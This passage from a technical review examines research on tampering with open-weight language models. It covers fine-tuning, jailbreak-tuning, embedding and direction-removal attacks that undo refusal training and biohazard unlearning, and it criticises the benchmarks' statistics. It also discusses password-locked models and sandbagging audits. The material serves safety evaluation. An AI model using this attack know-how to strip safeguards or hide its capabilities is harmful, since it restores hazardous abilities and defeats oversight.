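By this count, fine-tuning needs at most 1/37 as many passes as an optimised latent-space attack. But Che and colleagues warn that the passes aren't of equal size, because the attacks process texts of different lengths. This could change the comparison. A fine-tuning run that reads 128 texts of 512 tokens each processes 65,536 tokens. If each of the 600 passes of a latent-space attack handled one 100-token question, the attack would process 60,000 tokens, about as many as the fine-tuning run. Direction removal isn't in the table. It needs only forward passes to calculate its averages, so it avoids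 the more compute-intensive backward passes that both other attacks use.

The paper's figures for fine-tuning are also inconsistent. The main text gives limits of 16 steps and 128 examples for all fine-tuning runs, and the count of passes matches these limits. But the table of settings lists nine runs on the unlearned models, four of which use 400 examples. Three of those four take 50 steps and the other takes 25. The runs on refusal models stay within 16 steps and 64 examples.

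The mismatch weakens the claim that 16 steps always suffice, because some of the best scores may come from the longer runs. It doesn't change the general result, because even 50 steps is a short training run and five of the nine runs stay within 16 steps, including the single-step experiment.

### A wider test of refusals

Che and colleagues worked only with versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals in 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

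They ran nine attacks on every model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with LoRA and one by updating all weights, and another two did the same with harmful answers. A fifth used harmful data in French. Three used jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests framed in a particular way. The ninth was an embedding attack.

For each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 configurations per model. They discarded every configuration that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they chose the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. The limit on MMLU-Pro loss is meant to represent an attacker who wants a model that is both capable and compliant. Without it, the search could choose a badly damaged model. The fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B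 with the highest StrongREJECT score, for example, had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

Every one of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The mean scores for harmful fine-tuning were close together:

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, helpfulness set against safety | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
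| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style of the request | 0.76 |

The first attack in the table was the strongest of the nine attacks on 14 of the 21 models. Benign fine-tuning also made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability. Hossain and colleagues describe the embedding attack as comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

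Differences between models are harder to interpret as differences in safety. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, but they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were less specific and less convincing. Instruction-trained Llama models scored higher after attacks than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers. Post-trained Qwen3 models scored lower than their base versions, so the effect of post-training was not consistent across models.

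Hossain and colleagues repeated some of the attacks on two larger models, with 30 configurations each. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA was no less effective on these models, bringing Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### An uneven comparison

The embedding attack's low scores are weak evidence about latent-space attacks in general, because Hossain and colleagues ran it with only one configuration, taken from an earlier paper that had reported high success rates. They did not search for better settings because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. They ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, or 320 trials per model.

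The best of 40 trials can look much stronger than a typical one even if the attacks are equally good. If results across configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 40 random draws will be about 0.11 above the average, since the expected maximum is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. This advantage is larger than the 0.08 gap between the strongest and weakest harmful fine-tuning attacks in the table. The real search isn't random and the cap on lost ability removes some trials, so the actual advantage may be larger or smaller.

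The uneven search is somewhat realistic, because an attacker with a fixed compute budget could try seven or eight fine-tuning runs in place of one embedding attack. But this reasoning assumes the same budget for both attacks, and Hossain and colleagues spent at least 40 / 8 = 5 times as much compute on tuning each fine-tuning attack as on the embedding attack.

The choice of attack matters even more. The embedding attack is the only one of the nine that acts on activations. The benchmark omits direction removal, which had worked well and with little compute for Arditi and colleagues. It shows that well-tuned fine-tuning attacks beat one untuned embedding attack, but not how fine-tuning compares with direction removal on the same 21 models.

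The check against the cap on lost ability is also imprecise, because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 45% of them correctly, a relative drop of 10% is 4.5 percentage points, while the margin of error for a single score is about 4.1 points. Some configurations near the cap may therefore have passed or failed by chance.

### Results for defended models

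Only two of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly improved on the undefended model. One used contrastive representation learning (CRL), which trains the model to group its activations on harmful prompts together so that it can't respond to them in detail. CRL reduced the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

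The other was TAR, whose worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. As in the biology experiments, the defence had damaged the model before anyone attacked it. Its MMLU-Pro score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, but a judge that read the full replies raised the score only to 0.24. The cap may also have helped TAR. Because it is relative to the starting score, an attack could lower TAR's MMLU-Pro score by only 0.018, compared with 0.045 for the undefended model.

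Some of TAR's resistance seems to be real. It still refused 38% of requests on average after malicious tampering, while the undefended model refused 10%. The apparent size of this advantage depends on the judge. When a smaller model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT ratings scored the responses, TAR averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76.

Published models may not show a defence at its best, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to two Llama models and one Qwen model. Four, including CRL, left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended value on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 0.07–0.09 and still allowed average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect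 on the other two models. Some of these failures may not count against the original methods. For one defence, which retrains neurons associated with safety, Hossain and colleagues found no benefit with either their own code or the original code.

Many of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. With tuned settings, it reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, models with any version of either defence still scored at least 0.82. A defence like this could help a provider that screens its customers' fine-tuning data, but it wouldn't help against people who have the weights.

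### Following a model throughout fine-tuning

A score taken after an attack doesn't reveal how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. They attacked only the weights, with four different mixtures of training data, and combined the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

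TRI = (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

Safety at step *t* is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The paper's formula doesn't divide by the number of steps *T*, but its reported values, between 0.145 and 0.358, only make sense with that division.

Suppose two models both keep a capability of 0.6, and their safety falls from 0.75 to 0.35 during the attack. If one model fails at step 400 and the other at step 50, a test at step 500 gives them the same result. Their integrals differ:

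failure at step 400: 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35) ≈ 0.40

failure at step 50: 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.35) ≈ 0.23

The product partly prevents a model from making up for lost capability with high safety. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average capability was 0.144 and its average safety 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A model that scores so far below chance is probably failing to give valid answers, and the measure counts this as safety.

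A model that never learned much hazardous biology can also get a high value, because it scores well on safety throughout the attack. The integral doesn't compare the model with its own starting point, so it can't distinguish this case from one where a safeguard resisted the attack. The highest value, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected synthetic training data may explain the result.

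The differences between defences are also too small to rank them. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321, and a version with representation rerouting scored 0.297. The undefended model scored 0.316, but it was Llama 3.1 8B, a later release than the one the defences were built on. Changing one training setting of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and either defended model. Each test also used only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points for a single accuracy score. Some of the temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed observed during fine-tuning may therefore be noise.

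## Whether tampering predicts failures under ordinary prompts

A company that offers its model only as a text service needs to know how the model will respond to untried prompts. Tampering attacks could help in two ways. They can predict which models will fail worst under prompts if the same models fail worst under tampering. They can also give a cautious estimate of how much blocked capability prompts could restore, if tampering restores at least as much.

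A tampering attack can rank models by their risk under ordinary prompts without giving a cautious estimate of that risk, or the reverse. Suppose prompts restore 2, 6 and 10 percentage points of accuracy in three unlearned models. A tampering attack that restores 1, 3 and 5 points ranks the models correctly but understates the risk in each. An attack that restores 40 points in all three gives a cautious estimate for each model but can't rank them.

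Most of the evidence comes from the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested. They used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that don't exist yet, because none of the unlearning methods had trained against those five.

### Predictors and cautious estimates

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy under each tampering attack with the rise under the best of the five prompt attacks. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. The rises under the embedding attack, the early-layer perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated with the rise under prompt attacks.

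Fine-tuning on biology papers was a weaker predictor, probably because it worked on almost every model. For the best version from each of the eight unlearning methods, the correlation between the largest gain from tampering and the largest gain from prompts is only about 0.4, calculated from the published accuracies. With eight models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

The same fine-tuning attacks gave the most cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one using LoRA and the other updating all weights, did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

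The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied a private prompt attack as a stricter test. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked, so the others could not have adapted their unlearning methods to it. Its success correlated less strongly with tampering, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted it to some extent. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 models. The private attack beat fine-tuning on the other five, while the best of the five public attacks did so on only one.

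### How much the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out whether the eleven attacks exploit similar weaknesses. They tabulated the results with one row per model and one column per attack, subtracted each column's average, and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. The analysis finds the weighted combination of attacks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation.

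They take this as a sign that different attacks work through related mechanisms. In a talk about the study, Casper also presented it as evidence that attacks exploit common circuitry. But the procedure they describe doesn't put the attacks on the same scale, so attacks with large gains can dominate the result. Suppose the gains from nine attacks have a standard deviation of 3 points, those from two fine-tuning attacks have one of 15, and no two attacks are related. The total variance is

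9 × 3² + 2 × 15² = 531

and the three largest components have a variance of 15² + 15² + 3² = 459, or 86% of the total. A figure near 89% can therefore arise even when the attacks have nothing in common.

The correlations between individual attacks are more informative. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently with each other and with prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, pruning and benign fine-tuning fell into the same group as the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers were less similar to each other than prompt attacks were to latent-space attacks. In an appendix, Che and colleagues conclude that tampering probes models through different mechanisms than prompts do, which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation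 of the three components.

### What tampering adds to prompt tests

An evaluator will usually have run some prompt attacks already. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether tampering results improve a forecast based on prompts alone. They used linear regression to predict the gain from the most successful prompt attack:

predicted worst gain = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*g*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub>*g*<sub>4</sub>

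Each *g* is the gain from one attack that the evaluator has run, and the coefficients *b* are fitted by regression. The regression was fitted on the models from all but one unlearning method and tested on the models from the remaining method, to simulate a developer using an unfamiliar technique. With four predictors, the best set of prompt attacks reached *r* = 0.77, and the best set that could include tampering attacks reached 0.83.

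The size of this improvement is uncertain because the main text labels the two values *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual gains, but the chart it refers to shows *R*², the share of variation explained. That share rises from 59% (0.77²) to 69% (0.83²) if the values are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are already *R*².

The comparison also gives tampering an advantage. The analysis used six prompt attacks, including the private one, and each test left one out. The remaining five can form only 5 sets of four, but adding the six tampering attacks raises the number of possible sets to 330. The best of 330 sets tends to score higher than the best of 5, even if tampering adds no information.

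The test also favours prompt attacks in other ways. It predicted the largest gain from any of the six prompt attacks, so that gain often came from an attack that was also a predictor. Che and colleagues add that their two most effective prompt attacks have a correlation of 0.88, so leaving one out still leaves a close substitute. A truly new attack might resemble the known ones much less, which would make tampering more useful than the test suggests.

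Even the best forecasts were rough. With three predictors, the typical error was 0.0453 or more. The paper labels this as a percentage, but 0.0453% would be less than one question on the test, so the figure must be about 4.5 percentage points. That is large compared with the gains of 1 to 14 points that the best prompt attacks achieved on the chosen versions. Tampering also did not consistently help predict how well prompt attacks work on average, as opposed to how well the best one works.

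### Limits of the 65 models

All the models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them are successive versions from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models aren't independent and don't treat their *p*-values as formal tests. A standard formula for grouped data shows roughly how much this matters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* measures how similar models in the same group are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.8, the 65 models give about as much information as 65 / (1 + 7 × 0.8) ≈ 10 independent ones.

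Saving several versions of each model can also inflate the correlations. Che and colleagues chose training settings that made unlearning progress gradually, so early versions had lost less accuracy for an attack to restore. Suppose one version has lost 10 points of accuracy and a later one has lost 40. An attack that always restores half of the loss gains 5 points on the earlier version and 20 on the later one, while an attack that always restores a tenth gains 1 and 4. The two attacks' gains are perfectly correlated only because the later version had more accuracy to recover. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

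Predictions also transferred poorly to the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biology capabilities. The models' scores on that test had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. Che and colleagues removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio could already predict, then checked whether tampering predicted the rest. Most tampering attacks predicted it only weakly, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. Tampering on one set of questions may therefore reveal little about hidden knowledge that those questions don't cover.

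The refusal experiment covered only nine models and found no reliable correlation between tampering and the five public prompt attacks. With nine independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Tampering did correlate with the commercial multi-turn attack. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation in this experiment, but nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways, which makes that figure less impressive.

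### Tests on other models and with new prompts

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) studied a larger set of 33 open models. They combined six prompt attacks that together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if two judging models rated any of the replies harmful. They then tested how well three methods that need less compute predicted the result: an embedding attack, prefilling the start of the reply, and asking the harmful question directly.

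Embedding attacks were good predictors, which suggests that the nine-model experiment found no correlation for refusals partly because its sample was small. But asking directly ranked the models even better. Across six model families, its rank correlation with the combined attack was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two methods. Asking directly took about a second per request, the embedding attack about five seconds, and the combined attack nearly half an hour.

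Embedding attacks had an advantage with fewer than 50 requests. Most of the robust models answered under 5% of the direct requests, so a small sample may contain no harmful replies. Embedding attacks also tracked the combined attack's actual success rate more closely. Still, an evaluator who only wants to rank models by how well they refuse may not need access to their activations. Direct questions are probably less useful for comparing unlearned models, which all score near chance before an attack.

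In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern across attacks instead of models. Adversarial prompts that work better on their own also tend to do more damage when used in fine-tuning, though they warn that they had few data points. The larger benchmark by Hossain and colleagues can't test whether tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks, because it doesn't include any.

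Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) checked this more directly in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested the last saved version from each of the eight training runs on WMDP-Bio questions rewritten in ten ways, for example as a poem, in another language or with unrelated filler text in front. The table shows the largest gain in accuracy for each unlearning method, in percentage points.

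| Unlearning method | Best of the original five prompt attacks | Best tampering attack | Best of the ten later rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 14 | 47 | 22 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| Representation rerouting | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Representation noising | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| PullBack & proJect | 1 | 33 | 3 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 7 | 32 | 2 |
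| RMU | 8 | 31 | 3 |
| TAR | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The comparison is approximate because the first two columns of gains come from the version with the highest unlearning score, which isn't always the last version, and because the starting accuracies differ between the papers.

For ELM, one kind of filler text raised accuracy from 32.5% to 54.7%, well above the 38% reached by the best of the original prompt attacks. An evaluator who relied on the original prompts would have underestimated what prompts could recover. Tampering still recovered more, with accuracy reaching 71%. The same filler text raised accuracy by 18 to 25 points in ELM versions of Zephyr, Mistral and the base Llama 3 8B, so the weakness wasn't specific to one base model.

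Tampering was less useful for predicting which method would fail. It restored more than 30 points for seven methods, but the rewrites restored more than 4 points only for ELM, which was already the weakest method under the original prompt attacks.

The low scores elsewhere don't prove that the other methods are safe from prompts. Jang and colleagues call RMU's removal of knowledge robust because none of their rewrites raised the published Zephyr version's accuracy above about 34%. Yet Łucki and colleagues had restored all of that model's lost accuracy with direction removal and much of it with an optimised prompt. In that case, tampering correctly indicated a weakness that simple prompts did not reveal.

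### Why exceeding known prompts is not an upper bound

Let *g*(*a*) be the accuracy that attack *a* restores. The result for 64 of the 65 models is

max<sub>5 tested prompt attacks</sub> *g* ≤ max<sub>2 fine-tuning attacks</sub> *g*

A guarantee would require the left side to be the maximum over all possible prompts. That maximum is at least as high as the measured one, and the experiment gives no upper bound on it. An embedding attack covers every prompt of the same length only if it is unrestricted, and this study limited the size of its attack.

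The inequality can fail. Prompts beat tampering on the original Llama model, and tampering did not generally exceed the commercial attack on refusals. Even if the 65 models were independent, the five exceptions for the private attack would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. Che and colleagues also cite *No Two Devils Alike* as a reason to expect the mechanisms of tampering and prompt attacks to differ.

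Casper nevertheless argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, even for models whose weights are private. Casper reasons that if fine-tuning usually restores more than prompts do, a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand prompts. But nearly all the supporting evidence comes from models that fine-tuning broke easily. The TAR model came closest to withstanding fine-tuning, and later prompts also recovered little from it, but it could barely write fluent text. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds for a capable model that resists fine-tuning. A developer who trains against short fine-tuning attacks might also change the test result without making the model safer against prompts.

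## Experiments in which the hidden capability is known

An attack that restores an unlearned model's score may have elicited the knowledge or taught it. Researchers can tell which if they know what each model contains and run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge:

hidden knowledge ≈ accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack − accuracy of the never-taught model after the attack

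Suppose fine-tuning brings an unlearned model to 60% on a four-choice test and a never-taught model to 35%. About 25 points of the unlearned model's score then come from knowledge that unlearning left behind. The other 10 points above chance come from the fine-tuning itself, which may have taught the model some facts or only how to take the test.

Researchers have made such comparisons possible by planting an ability in a model and then hiding it, splitting a set of removed facts in two, and keeping a subject out of the training data.

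### Abilities hidden behind a password

Jain and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning on tasks defined by explicit procedures, so they knew which abilities each model had. They concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves an underlying ability intact and adds a thin transformation, which they call a wrapper, that makes the ability seem changed. Further fine-tuning on a task that needs the hidden ability brings it back with few examples. Refusal training and most unlearning are also fine-tuning, so this would explain why short attacks undo them.

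In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Because the ability can be measured with the password, any shortfall without it can be attributed to the attack. Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked ability, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. This is good evidence that fine-tuning elicited an existing ability, because a few examples from one domain could hardly teach the rest. When there were no demonstrations but answers could be graded, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better answers, often worked too, though less reliably.

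*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on models with planted abilities. Some were ordinary password-locked models. Others were harder to unlock because the researchers had also trained them to disrupt their own activations when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder models. An evaluator who relied on steering would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

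Password-locked models may make elicitation look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that abilities may be easier to elicit from these models than from models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of their own reasoning about the situation. Unlearning may also hide knowledge in a less orderly way than a password does. Experiments with locked models therefore show that fine-tuning can elicit a hidden ability, but not how often it would in a model that nobody had deliberately locked.

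### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They first define what removal would mean. Let *θ* be the weights before unlearning, *U* the unlearning procedure and *Y* the correct answer to a question. The procedure has removed the answer if

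*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a model had learned that date and then unlearned it, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make the model unlearn two sets of facts, *T* and *V*. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on *T* and tests it on *V*. The facts have to be independent. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model can answer the questions in *V* again, the answers must have come from its weights. Relearning from related text can't establish this.

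They used four sets of facts:

- events of the 20th century and their years
- academic questions from MMLU, grouped into categories with little in common
- 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark, left after they had aggressively removed questions that might overlap
- invented birthdays of invented people, which they first had to teach the model

Each attack trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which makes the unwanted text less likely while training on text the model should still produce) and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format.

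They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on *V* of the original model after the attack

For all three sets of facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. Fine-tuning still brought back much of the accuracy on the removed dates when RMU was made strong enough to lower accuracy on the retained material to only 25%.

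The rate overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract the 25% accuracy that guessing would achieve. If the original model scores 60% after the attack and the unlearned one scores 52.8%, the rate is 88%, but the share of above-chance accuracy recovered is (52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 79%. A model that only guessed would still have a rate of 42%. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which raises the scores slightly. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a recovery of this size.

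Two further experiments tested the attack itself. The first checked that the attack doesn't teach the model the answers it is tested on. The researchers fine-tuned a model that had never seen the invented birthdays on some of them and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance given a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The second experiment checked that the attack can find hidden knowledge, using a model known to retain it. The researchers trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of them, so the first half still held every birthday. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was 82% on the others, so the model had learned to hide particular people's birthdays. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays restored accuracy to 83%.

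The attack was much less successful on birthdays that the model had learned and unlearned in the ordinary way. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gives a rate of about 25% if the original model scores close to 100%, so the attack recovered little after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run is superficial and easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues' results suggest. The attack did recover the facts in an earlier version of their dataset, which accidentally gave some people two birthdays. Invented facts therefore exclude prior knowledge, but a method that removes them may fail on facts from pretraining.

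A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training the model to reveal some facts might not recover the others.

### When newer methods pass the test

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They noticed that activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions. Unlearning mainly changes activations along these directions, and fine-tuning easily reverses the change. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. One of the basic methods they tested, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of feed-forward networks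 away from their original values.

The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. The last column is the share of lost accuracy that the attack restored.

| Unlearning method | MMLU | Before attack | After attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
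| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

Unlike TAR in the earlier benchmarks, the method in the last row resisted the attack without destroying the model's general ability. But Xiao and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt that it removed the knowledge. They estimate that after *t* steps of fine-tuning, the share of the unlearning change that the attack has reversed along direction *k* is about

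1 − exp(−*cσ*<sub>*k*</sub>²*t*)

where *σ*<sub>*k*</sub>² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. If *cσ*<sub>*k*</sub>² is 0.05 for a dominant direction, 100 steps reverse 99% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 100 steps reverse only 5%, but 10,000 steps again reverse 99%. By this formula the knowledge is slow to return, not gone. Xiao and colleagues add an argument that the attacker's gradients along minor directions average out, so that even unlimited training could not reliably reverse the change. Their short attack can't determine which prediction is right.

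### Models that never saw the material

A model most clearly lacks knowledge when that knowledge was left out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored about half of them.

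Before attacking the models, O'Brien and colleagues examined what WMDP-Bio measures. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. Some of the recoveries in earlier studies may therefore reflect test-taking tricks. For instance, direction removal had brought Łucki and colleagues' NPO model to 45.1%, slightly below the accuracy of always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues discarded those 405 questions and kept 868. They also made a version that doesn't show the options together. In this version, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, after correcting for length.

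| Training data | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Options not shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They still scored well above 25% on multiple choice, so either some relevant knowledge got past the filter or the questions still contain some shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filter had only made the models less familiar with multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents of other multiple-choice material. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap between the models stayed the same.

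Benign fine-tuning gives the most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning elicits knowledge or teaches it. O'Brien and colleagues used Wikipedia text to fine-tune both the filtered models and unfiltered models that they had protected with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues list as representation rerouting. The protection from circuit breaking quickly disappeared, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Wikipedia text with no special biology content can bring out what a model knows but teaches it little about pathogens, so we would expect these results if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

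Fine-tuning on hazardous text is a different test because it teaches the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues ran four such attacks on each model, two with LoRA and two on all weights, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of biology papers. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards. They don't claim that the models would resist indefinitely, and they note that an attacker who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting the data to be the greater obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

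How long a filtered model resists may depend on the harmless background knowledge it lacks as well as the hazardous facts. The list of terms caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter therefore also removed a lot of harmless biology, and a model without that background may learn the hazardous part more slowly. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 new questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

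### A latent-space attack that raises scores without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also perturbed activations at five layers, with a perturbation optimised on 32 questions that were not in the test. The filtered models resisted this attack when the answer options were hidden, but it was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice version was the only tampering test in which filtering was not the best single defence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation gave the models general tricks for answering such questions.

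That explanation fits the evidence, because if the attack had uncovered leftover biology knowledge, the score should also have risen with the options hidden. The result weakens the case that accuracy recovered by a latent-space attack always reflects hidden knowledge, even when the same perturbation is used for all questions and the test questions are new. Those precautions keep the perturbation from containing the answers, but it can still make the model better at guessing. Better guessing may also explain some of the accuracy that Che and colleagues' latent-space attacks restored, since those attacks were also optimised on multiple-choice questions. Their fine-tuning attacks used running text, so this doubt applies less to them.

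### Slow recovery without missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning result invites the inference that a model which is slow to regain a capability doesn't have it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute this inference with an argument about scaling. In attention, the score that position *i* gives position *j* is a product of a query and a key, each computed with its own weight matrix. Multiplying one matrix by a number *α* and dividing the other by *α* leaves the score unchanged:

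(*αW*<sub>*Q*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)·(*α*<sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>*K*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) = (*W*<sub>*Q*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)·(*W*<sub>*K*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

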